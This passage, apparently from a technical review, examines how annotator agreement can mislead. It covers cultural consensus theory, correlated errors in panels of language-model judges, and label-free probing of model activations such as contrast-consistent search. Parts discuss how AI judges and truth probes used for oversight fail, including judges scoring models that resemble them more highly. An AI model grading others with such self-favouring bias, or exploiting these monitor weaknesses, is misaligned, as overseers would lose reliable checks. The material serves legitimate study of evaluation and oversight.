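Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the theory to compare people with language models. They took answers on 12 subjects from ten countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and put the same questions to ten language models, using six prompts for each country. They fitted one consensus to the people's answers and another to the models' answers, then compared the two answer keys and the share of variance explained by the first factor in each group.

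The results varied by subject. In the five countries with the least ethnic diversity, the models' key matched the human key on 88% of questions about corruption, and agreement was stronger among the models than among people, by 12 percentage points of explained variance. On happiness and well-being, the keys matched on only 36% of questions, and agreement was stronger among people, by about 31 points. On science and technology, agreement was again stronger among the models, by 15 points, but their key matched the human key on less than half the questions.

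These figures are hard to interpret for several reasons. The 60 sets of model answers for each country come from ten models with six prompts each, so they are not 60 independent informants, and repeated answers from one model can strengthen the apparent consensus. The study measures competence by the absolute size of an informant's entry on the first factor, so a negative entry, which Romney and colleagues treat as a sign that the theory doesn't apply, looks like ordinary competence. Many survey questions ask for personal values, whereas the original theory excludes idiosyncratic preferences because they have no shared answer to recover. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a high competence score means closer agreement with the majority pattern and shouldn't be read as better cultural knowledge.

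### Culturally correct and true

Of the 24 Guatemalan informants, 17 said that polio is not contagious. The reconstructed answer key therefore lists it as not contagious, with more than 99.99% confidence, although the virus spreads from person to person. The key shows what the townspeople believe about polio, but it would mislead a doctor who used it as medical advice.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a folk belief matches the facts on 90% of yes–no questions, and informants report the belief with 95% accuracy, independently of one another given the belief. Two informants agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$ of questions. The corrected agreement is 0.81, so the model gives each a competence of 0.9, which is an accuracy of 95%. On the facts, an informant is right when they report a correct belief accurately or a mistaken one inaccurately:

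$$0.90\times0.95+0.10\times0.05=86\%.$$

With more informants, the key approaches the belief and stops there:

| Informants | Key matches the belief | Key matches the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

When three informants agree, the model is 99.99% confident in their answer, but the answer is factually right only 90% of the time.

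As with the annotators who judged anger instead of abuse, no test of fit would reveal the problem, because the informants' answers satisfy all three axioms when the folk belief is the key. If the facts are the key, the answers violate conditional independence, since any two informants are both factually wrong on 9.25% of questions, compared with 1.96% if their errors were independent. By Kruskal's theorem, only one two-class model with conditional independence fits the answers, up to label swapping. Its key is the folk belief, so the method finds the belief.

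Every identifiability theorem based on conditional independence recovers whichever hidden variable makes the votes independent. That variable is called the "true label" in the proofs, whether or not it matches the truth. To conclude that it does, an analyst needs a separate reason to think that the facts are the only thing the annotators have in common.

Retesting informants doesn't show that their shared answers are true, because people who have learned the same false belief about polio would also repeat it consistently. Romney and colleagues cite a study in which Boster walked Aguaruna informants through gardens in Peru and asked them to name the varieties of manioc. Those who agreed most with others also agreed most with themselves when he asked again, and he took this as evidence that agreement reflects knowledge. That inference is reasonable for plant names, since the group's usage determines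 what a variety is called.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it is meant to recover the shared belief. The first axiom refers to whatever the cultural reality is, and Batchelder and Romney recommend the model for studying what members of a coherent group know when the researcher is an outsider. On this view, the polio answer is a finding about the town, and the key contains no error. The general-knowledge test doesn't contradict this, because Romney and colleagues say it doesn't represent a cultural pattern and use it only as an illustration.

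The defence works for ethnography but not for settling matters of fact. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* compares its prediction-based method with a Bayesian version of cultural consensus theory, and points out that the latter assumes the consensus answer is correct.

Even in ethnography, the answer key may not reflect what the informants believe. Their answers may also agree because they all misread a question in the same way, or because they all hide something embarrassing from a stranger, as some of the University of Maryland graduates may have done when asked about poor grades. If everyone in a town conceals the same practice from an interviewer, the model will treat the concealing answers as shared knowledge and assign the highest competence to the people who conceal the practice most consistently.

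## Panels of language models as annotators

Many developers now use language models instead of people to label data or to grade other models' answers. They often take a majority vote over models from different companies, hoping their errors will be independent. On items with known answers, the models are usually much more accurate than chance, but their errors are far from independent.

### Nine judges, about two votes

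*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, MNLI, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as the true one. The models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 72% and averaged 67.5%.

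Kohli measures dependence by converting it into a number of independent votes. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average correlation between two judges' scores. If every judge's score has variance $\sigma^2$, the share of $k$ judges who are wrong has variance $\sigma^2\,(1+(k-1)\bar\phi)/k$. For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

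$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.18.$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/\bar\phi$, so a panel with the same average correlation would have at most 2.6 effective votes, however many judges it included. Five of these judges already provide 1.96 on average.

Judges' errors can be correlated even under conditional independence, because every judge may find one class harder than another. But Kohli repeated the calculation within each true class and still found only 1.85 to 2.40 effective votes. The Dawid–Skene model assumes there is no such dependence within a class.

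The number of effective votes describes variance and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. To estimate what that accuracy would be if judges voted independently, Kohli simulated independent judges with the same confusion matrices as the real ones. The matrices varied with how much people disagreed about an item, which partly accounts for items that are hard for all the judges. The table compares the simulation with the real panel on MNLI, two other language-inference tasks and RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

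| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Predicted under independence | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. The panel was therefore wrong on 9% of the items where it was unanimous, whereas independent judges would almost never be wrong when unanimous.

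Changing the wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' output left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Mixing models from different companies helped little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and correlated at 0.60. Taking only the best judge from each family gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven.

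### How far the human labels explain it

The majority human label may be wrong, or the item may have no single right answer, and either can make judges' independent errors look correlated. Suppose two judges make independent errors and are each 90% accurate on a two-class task, and the reference labels are wrong on a random 10% of items. Measured against those labels, the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the same as in Kohli's panel.

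Noisy human labels may well explain some of the dependence between judges on MNLI. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel supplied only 2.67 effective votes. RewardBench doesn't take its correct answers from a vote of annotators, and the error correlation there was higher, at 0.44. Label noise is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

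Kohli also reports that human panels supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the models. Kohli simulates these panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, which also determine the true label. If most people make the same mistake on an item, the mistake becomes the true label and they count as correct. The comparison therefore can't detect the errors that people share most widely, and probably makes people look more independent than they are.

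### Thirty-two judges

Kohli's results cover one set of nine models, none of which is now at the frontier. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same three language-inference tasks and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. On MNLI, this implies an average error correlation of about 0.49. The larger panel supplied no more effective votes than the smaller one because its models' errors were more correlated.

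They also measure how closely the panel reproduces the split in people's labels, such as 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, which doesn't require a single true label. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the average squared distance between the panel's label shares and the human shares, and let $J$ be the expected squared distance if one randomly drawn person replaced the panel. With $m$ people drawn independently, the expected distance is $J/m$, so the panel is equivalent to $J/\mathcal{E}$ people. The 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding any number of similar judges would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A similar panel that labelled online comments as toxic or not was equivalent to 1.5 people.

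A third measure, based on the variety in the judges' deviations from the human shares, gives an effective panel size of 4.2 to 6.5. Li and colleagues prove that this variety can increase while the panel moves further from the human answers. Effective sizes are therefore comparable only if they measure the same thing.

Choosing the panel's members helped slightly. Li and colleagues checked every panel of five and of seven, and in every case some panel beat the one with the most accurate individual models. Replacing one or two members of that panel could raise its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points while making its errors more varied. The removed models ranked first to sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. Finding these better panels required gold labels for the items.

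### Shared wrong answers and rising capability

Larger studies examine which wrong answers models choose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

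This baseline treats every wrong option as equally tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead uses the remaining models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options are. This better identifies pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it discounts errors that all the models make, which harm a panel most.

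Dependence between models also appears in other tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were the pair that most often succeeded and failed on the same problems, although they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

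Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors. On the second leaderboard, their regression predicts 60% agreement on wrong answers for two average models from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with 130 models, comparing each with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Their measure is

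$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the value expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys could produce a similar trend. Suppose a key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, and the models' errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options. When the key marks two models wrong on the same question, they give the same answer 36% of the time if both are 60% accurate and 73% if both are 90% accurate. As real errors become rarer, a larger share of the apparent errors are correct answers that the key marks wrong. In this example, Goel and colleagues' measure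 rises from 0.02 to 0.19. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in one benchmark that all 37 models tested got "wrong", sometimes with the same answer. Such questions would be good ones to check for mistakes in the key.

The evidence that error correlation rises with capability is therefore suggestive, and newer work hasn't settled the question. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones, and cites both studies as support. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) suggests the opposite, since the deviations of its two best models had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. However, it measures how far responses drift, not whether labels are correct.

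Shared errors matter even with only one judge, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

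### Reweighting the votes

Kohli tried to close the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges by changing how the votes were combined. The Dawid–Skene model, fitted by EM, lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. It did best on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed 11% of the gap. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, estimated from gold labels, closed less than 1% of the gap on MNLI and left accuracy unchanged on the other tasks.

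The result for accuracy weighting is weak evidence about weighting in general. On MNLI the weights range only from 0.64 to 0.72, so any five judges outweigh any four, and the weights matter only when the plain vote is tied. Better weights can help, but finding them requires gold labels. Weights chosen to cancel correlated errors did better on RewardBench, closing 21% of the gap, but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. Giving all the weight to the best judge would close 46% of the gap on SNLI.

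### Separating quality from shared confounders

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model the dependence explicitly in *CARE*, without gold labels. They assume judges' scores depend on an answer's true quality and on hidden confounders, such as its length or style. One version of the method, CARE-SVD, extends the split that Varma and colleagues used to learn dependency graphs. Its low-rank matrix has one component for quality and one for each confounder, whereas theirs had only one, for the true label.

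As with pair tables, rotating the components leaves the low-rank matrix unchanged. To single out one rotation, Zhao and colleagues assume that the hidden factors are unrelated and differ in strength, and that each factor's list of judge weights is orthogonal to the others. If every judge gives quality a positive weight, an orthogonal confounder must have positive weights for some judges and negative weights for others. A preference for long answers that all the judges share therefore violates the orthogonality assumption. Their theorem allows small departures from orthogonality, but they note that violations are common in real data and adjust the weights with a rule of thumb.

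The other version, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are independent given both quality and the confounder. If quality and the confounder are each either high or low, there are four latent states, which the method recovers from three-way averages. It doesn't need orthogonality, but its recovery theorem assumes that the decomposition is unique. Kruskal's theorem doesn't guarantee this if the effects of quality and a confounder such as length are additive. Each group's four lists of average scores, one per latent state, are then linearly dependent, so its Kruskal rank is at most 3. The three ranks sum to at most 9, and Kruskal's theorem requires at least 10.

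Even a unique decomposition doesn't determine which factor is quality and which is the confounder. To tell them apart, both versions assume that quality causes the strongest shared variation in the judges' scores. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

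CARE was tested on 12 benchmarks with 11 to 20 small models as judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six scoring tasks. The largest reported reduction in error is 26.8% relative to majority voting, but only 8% relative to the best competing method on that dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on the other six tasks.

| | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best other competitor | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
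|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-Better | 70.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8 | 54.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beats majority voting on all six tasks and beats every competing method on five. CARE-SVD and the Dawid–Skene model each lose to majority voting on three. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other weighting schemes, but doesn't test any such method. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that modelling confounders can help panels of small models, but it isn't yet known whether it helps panels of stronger models as much.

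### When a panel beats a single judge

According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, Verga and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of three smaller models agreed with people more than GPT-4 did, at about a seventh of the cost. Kohli reconciles this with the nine-judge results by distinguishing the average judge from the best one. Voting cancels some errors that are particular to one model, so a panel usually beats its average member even when the models share many errors. It may still do worse than its best member, because the others can outvote that model when it is right.

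On MNLI, the panel was right on 72.0% of items, 4.5 points above the average judge and level with the best, Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o alone was right on 64.6%, so someone using it as their only judge would have gained about seven points by switching to the panel. On SNLI, the panel was 6.5 points below the best judge, so switching would have lowered accuracy for someone who already knew which judge was best.

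Finding the best judge requires gold labels. If errors are correlated at 0.39, the gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o on MNLI equals two standard errors at about 200 labelled items. The gap between Qwen3-32B and the runner-up, Llama 4 Maverick, reaches that level at about 3,500.

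## Features inside a single neural network: which assumptions fail

A single network can also supply many votes. A user can ask it the same question repeatedly, reword the question, or ignore its answers and read its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers read activations with probes, small classifiers that each pick out one feature. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) hoped that probes would reveal what a network represents as true even when it outputs something false, such as a common misconception.

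An analyst could collect hundreds of such votes and apply a Dawid–Skene or spectral method to them. The table shows whether each assumption behind those methods holds when every annotator comes from the same network.

| Assumption | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators report on the same label | Fails | Features track many different properties of the input |
| Errors are independent given the truth | Fails | The network computes every feature from the same input, through shared earlier steps |
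| Each annotator beats chance | Unsupported without labels | Nothing in a probe's direction shows which side means "true" |
| Confusion matrices are invertible | Arrangeable | The analyst can use varied probes and drop those that always give the same answer |
| The number of classes is known | Arrangeable | The analyst can ask only clear-cut yes/no questions |
| Items are sampled alike | Arrangeable | The analyst can draw questions at random from one pool |

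### Probes that report on different labels

A radiologist checking an X-ray for tumours knows which property to label, but a probe responds to whatever property its direction in the activations tracks, which could be truth, political slant or tone.

Suppose an analyst applies 25 probes to a set of political statements. Half the statements are true and, independently, half are left-leaning. Fifteen probes track truth with 80% accuracy and ten track political leaning with 90% accuracy, with independent errors about the property they track. The covariance matrix then has two components, with strengths $15\times0.6^2=5.4$ for truth and $10\times0.8^2=6.4$ for leaning. The leading eigenvector therefore tracks leaning, although fewer probes do, and labels based on it match the truth only half the time. The ten leaning probes act like the cartel in Parisi and colleagues' simulations.

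Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. They used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labelled for factual correctness and, independently, for political stance. Every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt asked about stance, and all but one method's still did when it asked about correctness. The exception was ensembles of PCA probes, which use the directions along which the activations vary most. On comments from a news site, almost every method labelled toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

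### Repeated samples of one model

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same item. Because each answer is sampled separately, the answers are independent given the item. The Dawid–Skene model requires them to be independent given the true label, which is a stronger condition because many items share a label.

Suppose every sample from a model is right on the same 80% of items and wrong on the rest. For any one item, the samples don't vary, so they are trivially independent. But among items whose true label is "yes", one wrong sample guarantees that every other sample of that item is wrong too. Any two samples are both wrong on 20% of items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent given the truth. They also agree on every item, so with balanced classes every covariance is 1 and the triplet formula gives an accuracy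 of 100%. Drawing more samples doesn't change the labels, which remain 80% accurate.

Most models are less extreme. Let $q$ be the probability that a sample is right on a particular item. Any variation in $q$ across items raises agreement between samples, just as items that every annotator finds hard raise agreement between annotators. The table compares four models that are each 80% accurate on balanced yes/no questions.

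| Chance that a sample is right | Accuracy estimated from agreement | Accuracy of a majority vote over unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every item | 80% | 100% |
| 95% on half the items, 65% on the other half | 83.5% | 100% |
| 90% on four-fifths of items, 40% on the rest | 86% | 80% |
| 100% on four-fifths of items, 0% on the rest | 100% | 80% |

The two models that look most accurate are the ones that extra samples don't help. The last column follows from a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) that the majority's error rate approaches the probability that $q$ is below one half as the number of votes grows. Unlimited samples would show exactly how a model divides its answers on each item, such as 60% "yes" and 40% "no", but not which answer is right.

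*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) similarly points out that provisional answers read from a model at several stages of one chain of reasoning tend to be wrong together, because later readings build on the same text as earlier ones. By contrast, according to the paper, a majority of independently sampled chains can outvote a mistake. This holds only for questions that the model answers correctly more often than not.

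Some models come close to the last row of the table. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to predict individual votes, with five runs per voter. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for 99.3–99.6% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. With two balanced options, an agreement rate of 99.3% would give an estimated accuracy of 99.6%, whatever the model's true accuracy. Using five runs instead of one had no statistically detectable effect on the error rate for the worst-predicted group of voters.

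*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's default answer and that answer is wrong. A check that looks for disagreement among samples will miss every such error.

### Prompts as annotators

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when resampling doesn't. *Ask Me Anything* (2022) asks a model each question through several prompts and combines the answers with a weak-supervision method. Majority vote usually did better than a single prompt, but the prompts differed in accuracy and their answers were highly correlated, so the paper estimates both accuracies and dependencies from the votes. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) also treats prompts as sources of labels, and combines the labels with a generalization of the Dawid–Skene model. It warns that automatic sources may have more systematic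 biases and correlations than human annotators.

Weighting can correct for a badly worded prompt. If one prompt's wording causes errors on a third of the items and the other prompts work as intended, the others will outvote it. But weighting can't correct a mistake that the model makes however the question is worded, because the prompts then share the same wrong answer. As with informants who share a folk belief, their votes can fit the Dawid–Skene model perfectly even where the shared answer is wrong.

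A dependency graph doesn't solve the problem either. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision* (2024) tries to identify which prompts are related, but notes that the responses alone may not fully show their correlations. A correct graph would link every pair of prompts that share the model's errors. If all the prompts share those errors, the graph has only one cluster, but Ratner and colleagues' condition requires three. A graph that groups prompts by similar wording might have three clusters, but the method would then estimate how well each prompt's responses match the model's underlying answer, not the true label.

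### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a network's activations without using labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method has five steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call the two texts $x^+$ and $x^-$.
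2. Feed both texts to the network and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to remove the difference between the words themselves.
4. Train a linear probe that assigns each text a probability $p$ of being true.
5. Average $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ to get the probability that the answer is "Yes".

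Training minimizes the average, over all questions, of

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalizes low confidence, because otherwise a probe could satisfy the first by giving every text a probability of one half.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Its average accuracy over five models was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on true labels. Putting a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seems to have found knowledge that no longer showed in the model's answers. But the researchers note that a series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual text rather than from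 the wrong answers in it.

$p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ both estimate the same probability, but the two texts in a contrast pair are not independent annotators. One probe produces both estimates from texts that differ by a single word, so anything in the question that misleads the probe is likely to affect both. Training also rewards agreement directly, whether or not the answers are right. Even two independent annotators would be too few to recover the true labels from agreement alone.

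### Any yes/no feature reaches zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss doesn't favour truth over any other feature. Let $h(q)$ be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$. Consider a probe with $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$. Its loss on each question is

$$\big[h(q)-(1-(1-h(q)))\big]^2+\min\{h(q),\,1-h(q)\}^2=0+0.$$

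The second term is zero because one of $h(q)$ and $1-h(q)$ is always zero. The probe's final answer is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, which equals $h(q)$.

The function $h$ could be the correct answer, its opposite, whether the question mentions an animal, or even a coin flip for each question. All $2^n$ possible sets of answers to $n$ questions reach the minimum loss. The general proof for arbitrarily correlated annotators has the same form, since any rule for assigning true labels fits the votes.

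A second theorem covers probes with a loss above zero. Any probe can be made to give any chosen set of answers, with no change in its loss, by replacing $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts wherever its answer differs from the chosen one. The theorem uses a corrected confidence term that treats 0 and 1 alike. A lower loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems show only that such probes exist. Training may never find them, and a linear probe may not be able to represent them. But the restriction to linear probes rules out little when there are few questions. If the activations have more dimensions than there are texts, a linear probe can generally reproduce any set of answers to the training questions that includes both "yes" and "no". With more questions, the result depends on how the network arranges its activations and how training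 searches for a probe.

### Banana and shed

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what training finds in practice. They used activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. They added a random word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

The label-free methods classified the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% with it. Two simpler methods, PCA and k-means clustering, sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS's results depended on its random starting values, but a substantial number of its 50 runs predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

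Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the final word still affects the comparison between the two texts in a contrast pair, even though both end with it. A network can represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana", so the difference between the two texts' activations depends slightly on the word. Leaving sentiment aside, this difference is $u+w$ for "Banana" prompts and $u-w$ for "Shed" prompts. CCS subtracts averages over the whole dataset, which removes $u$ but leaves $+w$ or $-w$. This remainder satisfies the consistency condition perfectly but has nothing to do with the film.

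Their remedy is to group similar prompts and subtract the averages within each group. They group prompts by the average activation of each contrast pair, which depends on the added word but largely not on the correct answer. With Mistral-7B, this raised CCS's accuracy on sentiment from 53% to 77% and PCA's from 51% to 81%. A probe trained on true labels reached 94%. Laurito and colleagues say that the method doesn't distinguish a network's own knowledge from its representation of someone else's beliefs.

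In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and had her call each review positive or negative at random. The label-free probes predicted her opinion but not the review's sentiment. The researchers note that the probes may instead have detected whether Alice's word matched the label in the text. Either way, the probes found something other than the correct answer.

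The effect is weaker in some models. One model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed it only after Alice repeated her opinion several times. In a subtler version, Alice answered wrongly only when a text was about a company. Nearly half the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched her answers, but PCA and k-means stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result with three other models.

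### Agreement among probes and layers

Several probes or layers can agree on a wrong label because their errors are related. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so probes on neighbouring layers read many of the same numbers. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the Alice experiment at different layers of Chinchilla, the probes predicted Alice's opinion at every layer they tried, so a vote among those layers would also have been wrong.

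Different methods also tend to agree. PCA ignores negation consistency, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. In Burns and colleagues' tests, PCA was 70.1% accurate, only 1.1 points below CCS.

Schouten and Bloem explain the similarity by training CCS with one term of its loss at a time (*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, 2025). The table shows the average accuracy over 30 random starts, using Llama-2-7b.

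| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The confidence term largely determines which direction the probe finds. A confident probe needs scores far from zero, so this term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. With the consistency term alone, the probe can settle on a direction along which they hardly vary, where every text scores about zero. Schouten and Bloem therefore measure inconsistency relative to variation, which lets them solve the problem directly, without random starts. Their version is about as accurate as CCS. On other datasets, CCS averaged as little as 48% accuracy and could vary widely between random starts.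 They attribute this to contrast pairs that don't isolate a single feature.

Adding more probes doesn't remove the bias towards prominent features. Suppose an analyst takes many random directions, scores every item along each, and applies a spectral method to the scores. The leading eigenvector gives the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. Any weighted sum of these scores is itself a score along some direction in the activations, and with enough random probes, these sums cover nearly every direction. The method therefore returns roughly the direction of greatest variance, which PCA would find without any votes.

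Using several PCA directions as annotators violates conditional independence if two or more of them track the truth. PCA picks directions whose scores are uncorrelated across the training data. When two directions both track the truth, that alone makes their scores correlated, so their errors must be correlated in the opposite direction to cancel this out.

Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either random or from PCA. In one version, each new probe got a weight of +1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half the examples and −1 otherwise. These ensembles were more robust to some distracting features but didn't solve the problem reliably.

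### Which side means "true"

Human annotators usually understand the question and try to answer it correctly, so it is reasonable to assume they beat chance. This reasoning does not apply to a probe. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, which reverses every answer, so on average half of random probes do worse than chance. CCS has the same ambiguity, because $h$ and $1-h$ both reach zero loss.

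Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each set of predictions both ways and reporting the higher accuracy, so a probe that was right on 29% of questions would score 71%. Canavan and colleagues likewise used labels to pick the direction of their label-free probes. This is reasonable for testing whether a feature is present, but someone without labels can't do it.

Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the direction without labels. If a probe puts two statements in different classes, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, so whichever class it falls into is "false". Swapping the labels can't undo this, because reversing true and false turns "and" into "or". However, the network has to evaluate the joined statement correctly. The test would also work for a probe that tracks Alice's beliefs, as long as those beliefs are logical,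 so it would identify the class of statements Alice believes are false.

For prompts, the assumption is more plausible because the network learned a meaning for the words "true" and "false" in training, but it can still fail. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained models' direct answers on three benchmarks were often no better than guessing, even with a carefully optimized prompt.

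### Assumptions the analyst can arrange

Whether the remaining assumptions hold depends largely on how the analyst sets up the study. With two classes, a confusion matrix is invertible unless the annotator is uninformative about the true label. A varied set of probes will rarely include one that is exactly uninformative, but many may be close, and those require more data. Asking yes/no questions fixes the number of classes at two, and drawing the questions from one pool makes the items alike.

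*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases. Without them, a two-class method still has to assign every statement to one of its classes. Canavan and colleagues tested what happens in this situation by mixing maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. The methods were about as confident about the value judgements as about the maths.

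It can also be hard to collect enough examples of both classes when one is rare and nobody has labels. In another test, methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no label-free method had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled number comparisons reached 0.87 with the larger of two models, because it didn't use the unbalanced examples.

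### Whether truth is prominent enough to find

Defenders of these methods can accept Farquhar and colleagues' theorem and still expect the methods to work. Among the probes with zero loss, training is more likely to find those that track prominent features. Truth may be one of the most prominent features because it helps a network predict so many kinds of text.

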